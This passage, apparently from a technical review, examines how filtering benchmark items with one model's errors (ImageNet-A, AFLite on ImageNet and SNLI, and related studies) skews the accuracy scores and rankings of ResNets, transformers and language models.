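| 2 | 200 | 600 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 50 | 600 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 25 | 600 | 2.0% |

Five independent answers are enough to lower the score to about what Hendrycks and colleagues measured. Their filter used twenty answers, but these were far from independent. The confidence limit should have removed still more toss-ups, because a network that nearly gave the right answer on one training run may well give it on the next.

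The formula remains exact under a strict filter if $a_F$ is the share of the pool that the whole filter removes. In the last row of the table, that share is 93.75%, and the correlation between the filter removing a photograph and the new model getting it right is 0.76. This correlation is almost the same as in the first row, although the score has fallen tenfold. A score near 2% is therefore compatible with quite ordinary similarity between two ResNet-50s.

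This argument rests on a toy model. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how much the crops and the confidence limit each contributed, and changing the crop is not equivalent to retraining the network. The true $\phi$ on the candidate pool may also be higher than 0.77. A network's choice between two breeds of terrier plausibly changes from one training run to the next, but ImageNet-A leaves out most such near-identical classes, so the remaining errors may be more stable. The students' selection, however, probably raised the new network's score by removing mistagged photographs.

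The example assumes that every ResNet-50 misclassifies the 600 hard photographs, but arithmetic can't show whether other networks do too. DenseNet-121 provides some evidence. With its measured correlation of 0.71 and 90% accuracy on the pool, it would score about 26% on the errors of a single ResNet-50, but it scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. So most photographs that survived the strict filter must also be hard for DenseNet-121. That makes sense if a photograph that two networks misclassify in every crop usually contains an obstacle that affects more than one set of weights, such as a very small object. DeiT-base scored 28.2% on ImageNet-A, so these obstacles are not equally serious for all networks.

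### When a hard test set still reveals accuracy on the original pool

A model's accuracy on the pool is the weighted average of its accuracy on the images the filter kept and its accuracy on those it removed. In the earlier example, one model scores 96% on the removed four-fifths and 16% on the kept fifth, and its rival scores 90% and 40%. Both average 80% on the pool.

Someone who knows only the kept-set score cannot do this calculation. The filter kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs. If a model scored 28.2% on those, its accuracy on all the dragonfly photographs could be anywhere from 3% to 92%, depending on how it did on the rest. The upper end is far more plausible for a decent classifier, but the score alone does not establish that.

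Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, worked out when a hard test set does allow researchers to recover accuracy on the original data. They divide the images into levels of difficulty. In slightly simplified notation, a model's accuracy is

$$R = \sum_h p(h)\,R(h), \qquad R(h) = \sum_{x} p(x \mid h)\,R(x)$$

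where $p(h)$ is the share of images at difficulty level $h$, $R(h)$ is the model's accuracy at that level, and $R(x)$ is its result on a single image $x$. The term $p(x \mid h)$ is the probability of drawing image $x$ from among the images at its level. Plotting $R(h)$ against $h$ gives what they call the model's characteristic curve.

A test set with more hard images has a different $p(h)$. If $p(x \mid h)$ is the same in both sets, the characteristic curve stays the same, and researchers can recover the original accuracy by weighting the accuracy at each difficulty level by that level's share of the original set. Builders can therefore include any number of hard images, as long as they choose images within each level as if drawing at random from the original data.

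Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object). They defined an image's difficulty as the average error of a group of existing models on it. For each collection they built a harder version, half of it a random sample and half the hardest images from a part they had held back. They trained a convolutional network and a simpler neural network on it, measured accuracy in five bands of difficulty, and reweighted the bands to estimate accuracy on the original data.

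For this way of building the harder set, the reweighted estimate was within 0.8 percentage points of the measured accuracy for both networks on all three collections. For example, the convolutional network trained on the harder CIFAR-10 scored 69.1% on the harder test images. The reweighted estimate of its accuracy on the original images was 76.4%, and its measured accuracy was 76.7%.

They then forced the added hard images to contain equal numbers from each class. This breaks the condition because it changes which images appear at a given level. On Fashion-MNIST, the estimate for the simpler network was 78.8%, while the measured accuracy was 75.0%. The other errors were at most about 1.4 points, so a mild violation does not necessarily ruin the estimate. These tests all used small images with ten classes, and the hard images came from the same collection as the easy ones.

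Mehrbakhsh and colleagues did not apply the condition to ImageNet-A, but the way its builders selected the photographs violates it badly. Most obviously, the filter left the easy levels almost empty. Reweighting cannot restore a level with no photographs, because it has no accuracy to reweight.

The difficulty levels that remain are also distorted. Among photographs that half of a varied population of models get wrong, there might be some that convolutional networks get wrong and transformers get right, and others where the reverse is true. A ResNet-50 filter keeps mostly the ones that convolutional networks get wrong. At this level, convolutional networks therefore score lower on the remaining photographs than they would have before filtering, and transformers score higher. Grading the photographs afterwards with a population of models would not correct this, because the photographs that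 would balance the comparison are no longer in the set.

The later steps add further distortions. The cap on repeated confusions changed the mix of photographs, much as the equal class sizes did on Fashion-MNIST. To correct for the cap and the manual selection, researchers would need to know each photograph's chance of passing both, which nobody could calculate for the students' choices.

A theorem by Mania and Sra leads to a similar conclusion about rankings. They wanted to explain why models' accuracies on a new test set often fall close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the old one. They assume that stronger models get right nearly everything that weaker ones do. They also assume that patterns of success and failure, such as "models A and B are right and C is wrong", are about as common in the new set as in the old. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a replacement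 test set that was not filtered on model errors, such patterns became at most 31% rarer or 38% more common, apart from a small allowance. Filtering removes every pattern in which the filter model is right. If the models being compared include the filter model or its close relatives, the theorem gives no reason to expect accuracy on the pool to predict accuracy on the kept images.

The team could have avoided much of the difficulty with a small change, which was to keep random samples of both the removed and the surviving photographs. For dragonflies, the filter removed 72,488 photographs and left 8,925. If the team had set aside a few hundred from each group before applying the cap, researchers could test any new model on both samples and weight the results at 89% and 11%. This would estimate the model's accuracy on the whole dragonfly pool, including mistagged photographs, whichever model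 had done the filtering.

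## Is ImageNet-A harder for ResNets than for other architectures?

Hendrycks and colleagues regard the low scores on ImageNet-A as evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses, because networks that weren't used in the filtering also fail on the photographs. But many of those networks resemble ResNet-50, the filter model, and resemblance alone can lower a score, according to the correlation formula. If the photographs are hard mainly for networks similar to ResNet-50, scores should rise as networks become less similar to it, even when their accuracy on ordinary photographs stays the same.

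### Scores by resemblance to the filter model

An exact copy of a filter model should score zero. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.00% for a pretrained ResNet-50, meaning it got none of the 7,500 photographs right. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) also lists 0.0% for a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The version that ships with PyTorch has the same ImageNet accuracy, so those widely used weights were very probably the ones in the filter.

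Li and colleagues also trained this network for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) on larger images, 800 by 600 pixels instead of 224 by 224. Its score rose to 3.91%. Three other convolutional networks gained only 1.1 to 1.6 points from the same training. The ResNet-50 gained two or three points more than they did, and this difference is about equal to the score of a ResNet-50 retrained from scratch. This suggests that using the filter's exact weights lowers a network's score by two or three points.

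The next table lists networks roughly in order of how closely they resemble the filter model. Li and colleagues reported the first score, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported the others. Random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%.

| Network | Relation to the filter model | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, published weights | Probably an exact copy | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | Same architecture | 2.17% |
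| ResNet-18 | Same design, fewer layers | 1.15% |
| ResNet-101 | Same design, more layers | 4.72% |
| ResNet-152 | Same design, still more layers | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-50 v1b | ResNet layout with different blocks | 14.59% |
| DenseNet-121 | Different convolutional design | 2.16% |
| VGG-19 | Older convolutional design | 2.11% |
| AlexNet | Oldest convolutional design here | 1.77% |
| DeiT-small | Transformer, no convolutions | 19.1% |
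| DeiT-base | Larger transformer | 28.2% |

A model's resemblance to the filter model clearly does not determine its score. Res2Net-50 keeps ResNet-50's overall layout but scores nearly seven times as high as a retrained ResNet-50. DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and AlexNet are not ResNets, yet they score no higher than the retrained ResNet-50. Within the ResNet family, adding layers nearly tripled the score.

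However, the networks also differ in training recipe and in accuracy on ordinary photographs, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not list beside these scores. DeiT-base could score higher because it has no convolutions, because it is a better classifier in general, or because it was trained with heavy data augmentation.

### What scores near 2% can show

The older networks are the main evidence for a shared weakness, but AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is weaker evidence than some of the others. It makes far more mistakes on ordinary photographs than a ResNet-50 does, so it would probably do badly on any set of hard photographs, whichever model had selected them.

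DenseNet-121 is a better test because its ImageNet accuracy is within about two points of ResNet-50's. On ImageNet-A, it classified about one fewer photograph correctly than the retrained ResNet-50, so few of the selected errors can be specific to ResNets.

All these scores are close to zero, so an advantage for one family would amount to only a few dozen photographs. Two results hint at such an advantage. AlexNet got about 46 more photographs right than ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is much more accurate on ordinary photographs. A version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, scored 2.95%, getting about 58 more photographs right than the retrained ResNet-50. A penalty for resembling the filter model would produce both results.

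Retraining can also produce differences of this size. For *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained their own ResNet-50 with a standard recipe. It scored 3.2%, classifying about 77 more photographs correctly than the one Hendrycks and colleagues trained. The older networks' scores therefore rule out a large advantage for other convolutional designs of the time, but they don't show whether there was a small one.

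### Changing the training but not the architecture

Hendrycks and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed at ResNet-50 and changed how they trained it. Most of their changes were forms of data augmentation:

| Change to the training | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.17% |
| Style transfer: repaint training photographs with textures from artworks | 2.30% |
| AugMix: blend several altered copies of one photograph | 3.8% |
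| Cutout: blank out a random region | 4.4% |
| MoEx: exchange statistics of internal features between images | 5.5% |
| Mixup: blend two photographs and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix: paste part of one photograph into another | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on Places365, a dataset of scenes | 1.56% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |

"Natural Adversarial Examples" describes the results of augmentation as lacklustre, which is fair if the aim is a reliable classifier, since the best of these methods still misclassifies more than 92% of the photographs. But CutMix more than tripled the score without changing the architecture. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix scored higher than an ordinary ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers.

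The Places365 experiment tested whether a network with different internal features would make different errors. Earlier research had found that networks trained to recognise scenes develop more detectors for objects and fewer for textures. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on scenes, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K, but its ImageNet-A score fell slightly. This is weak evidence against the idea, because fine-tuning may have replaced many of the features that made the network different.

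Pretraining on ImageNet-21K added 9.24 points. It exposed the network to roughly ten times as many images as training on ImageNet-1K alone, so both the amount and the variety of data changed.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its top-1 accuracy stayed below 2% and its top-5 accuracy below 5%, against 2.5% top-5 accuracy for guessing. A consistent difference in style between ImageNet-A and ImageNet is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the network could have adapted to it during fine-tuning. But 80% of ImageNet-A is only 6,000 photographs, or about 30 per class, compared with nearly 1,300 per class in ImageNet-1K. The cap on repeated confusions also removed many examples of the most common mistakes, which further training would have corrected most easily.

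### ResNets and transformers with the same training

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them at every layer. A ResNet uses convolutions, which combine only neighbouring parts of the image, so it needs many layers to connect distant ones. DeiT is a vision transformer whose training recipe lets it learn from ImageNet-1K alone.

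Hendrycks and colleagues noted that DeiT's training recipe might explain its high scores. DeiT-small scored about 4.5 points higher than Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of parameters (adjustable weights). DeiT's recipe includes Mixup, which had raised a ResNet-50's score by 4.4 points.

Bai and colleagues tested this explanation. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-small for 100 epochs each, and the models reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 scored 3.2% and the DeiT-small 12.2%. Training the ResNet-50 with DeiT's full recipe raised its ImageNet-A score only to 4.5%.

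A training recipe designed for one architecture may not suit another, so they also changed its parts one at a time. Changing the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser, which control how training adjusts the weights, changed the score by at most 0.2 points. Augmentation mattered more, and the best combinations raised the ResNet-50's score to 6.3%. This closed about a third of the original nine-point gap, but DeiT-small still scored nearly twice as high.

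Bai and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student network is trained to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-small scored 5.2%, and a DeiT-small taught by a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. Both students scored much closer to other networks of their own architecture than to their teachers, which is good evidence that architecture affects the score. A hybrid that attached transformer layers to the early part of a ResNet-18 scored 1.1 points higher than a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe, but lower than DeiT-small.

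After longer training, the gap looks smaller between models with similar ImageNet accuracy. With DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe, the ResNet-50 scored 8.8% on ImageNet-A and DeiT-small scored 19.2%, but DeiT-small was now 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues therefore compared DeiT-small with a ResNet-101, since their ImageNet accuracies were close, at 79.9% and 80.2%. The ResNet-101 scored 17.6% on ImageNet-A, only 1.6 points less than DeiT-small. In a second pair, a ResNet-200 scored 23.8% on ImageNet-A and DeiT-base scored 27.9%.

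Both ResNets were slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the transformers they were compared with. Interpolating linearly between the results for the three ResNets, we estimate that a ResNet with DeiT-small's ImageNet accuracy would score about 16.3% on ImageNet-A, 2.9 points below DeiT-small. By the same method, DeiT-base is about five points ahead of a ResNet with equal ImageNet accuracy. Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are much more robust than convolutional networks. On ImageNet-A, their longer training runs support a more modest advantage for transformers, although the ResNet-101 needed about twice as many parameters as DeiT-small to come this close.

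Bai and colleagues did not include the ResNet-50 that Wightman and colleagues trained to 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet. It would have been a nearly ideal comparison for DeiT-small, because it has the filter model's architecture and is close to DeiT-small in size and accuracy.

### Convolutional networks with newer designs

Two of the researchers who made that comparison later worked on a study that reached a different conclusion. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave convolutional networks several features of transformers, but not self-attention. They split the image into patches at the start, used larger kernels (the windows a convolution slides across the image), and removed some of the activation and normalisation layers. They trained almost every network with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe.

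At the usual 224 pixels, the plain ResNet-50 scored 7.0% on ImageNet-A, the four redesigned networks scored between 11.8% and 14.0%, and DeiT-small scored 19.9%. The redesigns therefore closed about a third to a half of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-small. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 1.8 points lower than the one Bai and colleagues had trained for 300 epochs, even though its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher. Differences of a point or two between studies are therefore not good evidence about architecture.

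The scores also depended on the size of the test images. At 320 pixels, the ResNet-50 scored 15.5%, the redesigned networks between 19.0% and 22.3%, and DeiT-small 23.6%. The larger images more than doubled the ResNet-50's score but added only 3.7 points to DeiT-small's. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small.

Liu and colleagues redesigned the ResNet more extensively, changing a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled Swin, a transformer that applies self-attention within small windows of the image. The result, ConvNeXt, still uses only convolutions. A better training recipe raised the original network's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and the design changes raised it to 82.0%. The recipe accounted for nearly half of the improvement on ordinary photographs.

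The next table compares convolutional networks with transformers of similar ImageNet accuracy, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. The accuracies are in the same order as the model names.

| Study | Convolutional network and transformer | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | Transformer's lead on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 100 epochs | ResNet-50 with its best recipe, DeiT-small | 75.7%, 76.8% | 6.3%, 12.2% | 5.9 |
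| Bai and colleagues, 300 epochs | ResNet-101, DeiT-small | 80.2%, 79.9% | 17.6%, 19.2% | 1.6 |
| Bai and colleagues, 300 epochs | ResNet-200, DeiT-base | 82.1%, 81.8% | 23.8%, 27.9% | 4.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Best redesigned ResNet, DeiT-small | 79.9%, 79.8% | 14.0%, 19.9% | 5.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T | 82.1%, 81.2% | 24.2%, 21.6% | −2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B | 83.8%, 83.4% | 36.7%, 35.8% | −0.9 |

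ConvNeXt's lead over Swin comes with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, and small differences in ImageNet accuracy can go with large differences on ImageNet-A. Swin-B is 2.2 points more accurate than Swin-T on ImageNet and 14.2 points more accurate on ImageNet-A, or about 6.5 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy. At that rate, a Swin with ConvNeXt-T's ImageNet accuracy would score about 27.4% on ImageNet-A, and one with ConvNeXt-B's would score about 38.4%. ConvNeXt-T scores about three points below its estimate and ConvNeXt-B about two points below. This adjustment is rough because it relies on a line through two networks, but it suggests that ConvNeXt has no lead once ImageNet accuracy is taken into account.

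Still, a convolutional network made by modifying a ResNet-50 can score 36.7%. Li and colleagues measured 38.09% for EfficientNet-B7, which has 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet, using images of 600 by 600 pixels. *From Xception to NEXcepTion* (2022) describes modernised versions of Xception, an older convolutional network. All of them beat the original on ImageNet-A and came close to the best convolutional networks and transformers of the time. These results show that the filter did not make ImageNet-A nearly impossible for convolutional networks in general.

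*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) tests one design choice in a more controlled way, by training the small ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet-1K for 120 epochs with kernels from 3 by 3 to 51 by 51 pixels. The largest kernels barely improved accuracy on ImageNet but continued to improve robustness, measured on several test sets including ImageNet-A. "Convolutional network" is therefore too broad a category to explain a score, because designs with small and very large kernels can behave quite differently.

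### Relative performance on filtered and unfiltered sets

A transformer might lead on ImageNet-A because it copes better with unfamiliar photographs of every kind. If so, it should also lead on shifted test sets that weren't built from a ResNet-50's errors. Bai and colleagues found this pattern when comparing DeiT with plain ResNets: DeiT did better on ImageNet-A, on artificially corrupted photographs, and on photographs with altered textures.

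The newer convolutional networks, by contrast, beat comparable transformers on some other test sets but trail them on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues' redesigned ResNets beat DeiT-small by 3.7 to 6.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet classes, and also beat it on photographs with altered textures, but they trailed it by 5.9 to 8.1 points on ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt beats Swin on ImageNet-Sketch by about three to five points after the same kind of adjustment for accuracy, but falls slightly behind on ImageNet-A. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) paired ConvNeXts with Swins of nearly equal size and ImageNet accuracy, and the ConvNeXts did better on a set of computer-generated images.

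A larger comparison also supports this. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) tested 49 architectures trained with the same settings and concluded that convolutional networks handle natural variation better than transformers of comparable size. On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, two sets of artificially corrupted photographs, the best five networks were all convolutional. But on ImageNet-A, the best five were, in order, Swin-B, ResNeXt-101, Swin-S, RegNetX-6400M and ResNet-152, and the two Swin models are transformers. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Swin-B was only fifth and Swin-S was not in the top five. On ImageNet-O, which was also filtered with a ResNet-50, four of the best five were transformers.

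This ranking also shows that ResNets can do well on ImageNet-A. ResNeXt-101, a close relative of the ResNet, and ResNet-152, a deeper version of the filter model, both finished in the top five of 49. They may have benefited from the shared training settings, though, because identical training can favour one family. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT's optimiser made a ResNet-50 about one point less accurate on ImageNet, and that DeiT learned poorly without heavy augmentation.

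The filter could explain why transformers do relatively better on these two sets. ImageNet-A excluded any photograph that either ResNet-50 got right, even if a transformer got it wrong, but could include photographs that a transformer got right and both ResNet-50s got wrong. Small objects are a plausible alternative explanation for ImageNet-A. At 320 pixels, Wang and colleagues' redesigned networks trailed DeiT-small by only 1.3 to 4.6 points. If convolutional networks lose more accuracy than transformers when an object occupies few pixels, they would do relatively badly on any collection of small objects, even one that wasn't filtered using a ResNet-50.

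### Similar kinds of failure in 2,200 models

A different kind of evidence for shared weakness comes from the reasons why models fail. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, asked trained annotators to describe all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The annotators compared each photograph with three typical examples of its class and noted which of 16 factors set it apart, such as an unusual pose, a different background or an object that hid part of the view. The researchers then examined the mistakes of 2,200 models. For each factor, they calculated an error ratio:

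$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all images}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that a model makes mistakes twice as often on those images as overall. For example, one vision transformer got 16% of all images wrong. Its ratios for texture, hidden objects and unusual subtypes of a class were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it got about a third of those images wrong.

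Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found similar ratios whatever the architecture, the amount of training data or the training method. Differences in texture, unusual subtypes and partly hidden objects were consistently the hardest for the models. Among 209 models examined more closely, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well. Most of these models were convolutional, so this result is weaker evidence about transformers.

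The typical examples were the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. The choice of network probably had little effect on the annotations, because 115 more accurate models classified an average of 99.4% of those examples correctly.

The finding makes it more plausible that photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them would also be hard for other networks. But two models can have the same weaknesses and still fail on different photographs. Suppose 1,000 photographs show partly hidden objects and two models each get 300 of them wrong. Their error ratios for that factor would be the same whether they failed on the same 300 photographs or had no failures in common. In the second case, a test set built from one model's errors would contain none of the photographs that the other got wrong. Another limitation is that *ImageNet-X* describes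 ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of the main sources of error it reports, unusual subtypes such as a less common breed, may matter less in ImageNet-A, whose builders avoided classes that are easy to confuse.

### Exact weights, recipe and architecture

The published ResNet-50 scores zero because of how the images were selected, so that score should not represent ResNets in any comparison. A ResNet-50 retrained with a standard recipe is a fairer baseline and scores 2% to 3%. Even that underestimates the architecture, which reaches 7.0% to 8.8% with DeiT's longer recipe and 15.5% if the test images are also larger. Comparing a new transformer with an old ResNet-50 therefore measures several years of progress in training as well as the difference in architecture.

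Some of the difference seems to come from architecture. With the same or similar training and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, DeiT leads ResNets by roughly two to six points, and the distillation experiments make it unlikely that the training recipe explains the whole lead. But ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scores nearly the same as Swin, a transformer, so convolutional networks are not all equally disadvantaged. Transformers do relatively well on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, which suggests that filtering with ResNet-50 contributed to the gap. To find out how much, researchers would have to filter the same kind of photographs with a different model.

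## What happens when a different model does the filtering

The second round of filtering for ImageNet-A-Plus, a later revision of ImageNet-A, also used a ResNet-50, so it doesn't show what a different filter model would change. The most thorough tests of changing the filter model come from language research, and most used an algorithm called AFLite.

### How AFLite works

AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, removes the examples whose labels are easiest to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed the algorithm and applied it to both language and images. They wanted to remove examples that models can solve through accidental patterns in the data, without anyone having to identify those patterns first. The algorithm has six steps:

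1. Train a model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Run every other example through the model and store its internal description of the example, a list of numbers called features. The features stay fixed from then on.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, on the features of the training part, and let it predict the labels of the held-out part.
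3. Repeat this with many different random splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold $\tau$.
6. Return to step 2 with the smaller dataset. Stop when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to the intended size.

If example $i$ was in the held-out part $n_i$ times and the classifiers predicted its label correctly $c_i$ of those times, its predictability score is

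$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

An image that the classifiers label correctly in 48 of 50 attempts scores 0.96 and will probably be removed in an early round. The filter model here is the network that supplies the features, since the linear classifiers can only use what those features contain.

The repeated rounds make the filter stricter. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable examples from a language dataset in a single round with a single model, the language model RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left. It scored 62.6% on a set of the same size produced by the full procedure. Scores on a filtered set therefore depend on how strict the filter is as well as on which model does the filtering.

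### AFLite on ImageNet

For the image experiment, Le Bras and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, on 20% of the ImageNet training images. They used its features to filter out half of the other 80%, which left 40% of ImageNet. They also filtered the validation images, then trained eight networks on the filtered training set. For comparison, they trained the same networks on all of ImageNet and on a random 40% of it.

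| Network | All of ImageNet | Random 40% | Filtered 40%, filtered validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 75.1% | 57.3% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 62.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.4% | 65.9% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1% | 70.1% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

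Le Bras and colleagues emphasise that EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. About a quarter of that fall comes from training on fewer images, since training on a random 40% of the images lowers accuracy to 78.8%. The other 15.3 points come from filtering both the training and the validation images.

The eight networks rank in the same order in the last two columns, and EfficientNet-B7 loses the fewest points between them, even though the features used for filtering came from its own architecture. A penalty for resembling the filter model would be easier to detect in EfficientNet-B0, which is about as accurate as the middle-sized ResNets. If we interpolate between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, a ResNet that matched B0's 69.6% in the middle column would score 51.3% after filtering. EfficientNet-B0 scores 50.2%, so any penalty for its family is only about one point.

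This result is much milder than the ImageNet-A scores might suggest, probably because AFLite is a much milder filter. It removes images that classifiers nearly always get right and keeps those they get right half the time. The ImageNet-A filter removed a photograph if just one of twenty predictions was correct. EfficientNet-B7 can still classify most of the AFLite validation set, whereas the published ResNet-50 gets nothing right on ImageNet-A. Because the AFLite set still contains images of varying difficulty, general accuracy can still determine most of the ranking. But Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet with only one network, so we cannot tell whether ResNet features would have produced a different ranking.

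"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" also uses ImageNet-A to test whether training on filtered data helps a model classify unfamiliar photographs. EfficientNet-B7 scored 8.5% after training on a random 40% of ImageNet and 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept. It scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, so the images AFLite removed as redundant are still useful. The images AFLite kept were more varied than those it removed. In the monarch butterfly class they included a cocoon, and an unpredictable image like this may also have a disputable label.

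### SWAG, BERT and a dataset filtered three ways

SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday events, provided an early warning about dependence on the filter model. Each question gives the start of a scene and four continuations, one of them correct. In an example from *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the correct continuation is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. *SWAG* (2018) describes 113,000 such questions, screened with a committee of baseline models.

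The best model at publication scored 59%. Two months later BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, reached 86%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) takes this as evidence that filtering can produce test sets that are hard only for the models that existed at the time.

The jump is compatible with that reading but doesn't establish it, because BERT also did much better than earlier models on unfiltered tests. Text generators wrote SWAG's incorrect continuations, and Le Bras and colleagues warn that in such datasets a model may learn to tell machine writing from human writing. If BERT did this, neither the committee's blind spots nor BERT's grasp of everyday events would fully explain its score. ImageNet-A does not have this problem, because all its photographs are real.

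SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, allows a better comparison. A model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI three times with AFLite, using features from BERT, from RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT), and from ESIM, an older kind of network. They trained and tested each model on each filtered version:

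| Model tested | Unfiltered | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, with different word features from the filter | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The three models rank in the same order under every filter, but the gaps between them change. RoBERTa leads BERT by 4.2 points under the ESIM filter, by 9.6 under BERT's, and by 5.6 under RoBERTa's. BERT leads ESIM by 13.2 points under the ESIM filter and by 7.6 under BERT's. In both pairs, the gap is wider when the weaker model did the filtering than when the stronger one did. The correlation formula predicts this pattern if a filter lowers its own model's score more than other models' scores. The filtered versions differ in size, so the exact amounts are less reliable than the pattern.

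RoBERTa is 4.5 points ahead of individual annotators on the unfiltered data and 15.2 points behind them after filtering with its own features. People and RoBERTa make different mistakes, so a set that concentrates RoBERTa's mistakes favours people. A finding that models lag behind people can therefore depend on whether a model or a person selected the questions.

These results also count against Basart's claim that AFLite examples do not transfer to weaker models, because the set filtered with RoBERTa was harder for BERT and ESIM than for RoBERTa.

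### Eighteen filter models and four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the choice of filter model in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 pretrained language models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa, both as a filter and as a model under test. They did this for four datasets: SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

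Phang and colleagues altered AFLite so that its simple classifiers learned only from training examples and the final comparison used only the filtered test examples. All the models under test could then train on the same unfiltered data. This removes a complication from the SNLI experiment above, where the training set changed along with the test set. They also trained separate copies of a model for supplying the features and for testing, and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

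Stronger filter models generally made the test sets harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. Random guessing would score about 33%. However, the weakest models' scores rose slightly on three of the datasets as the filter models became stronger. This supports Basart's claim about transfer, but only for models much weaker than the filter model.

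The rankings depended heavily on the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the order of the models. On the two multiple-choice datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the order varied from one filter to the next. When a model was tested on examples selected with its own features, it typically fell several places and never rose. The weakest models could not fall because they already ranked at the bottom.

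Phang and colleagues point out that some of the changes in rank may be noise. If a filter leaves only questions on which all models are close to guessing, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Ranks also shift easily because the best models started so close together, with six of the 18 within 1.2 points of one another on the full MNLI test set. But noise would move models up as often as down, so it cannot explain why filtering with a model always put that model at a disadvantage.

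How far this applies to ImageNet-A depends on what "its own filter" means. Two copies of a pretrained language model start from identical weights, even if researchers then train them separately on a task. The nearest equivalent in image classification is the published ResNet-50, or a further-trained version of it. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch is a weaker match because it has the same architecture but different starting weights. Nearly all of the 18 models had the same basic transformer design, so the study gives clear evidence of a penalty for shared weights but much weaker evidence of one for shared architecture.

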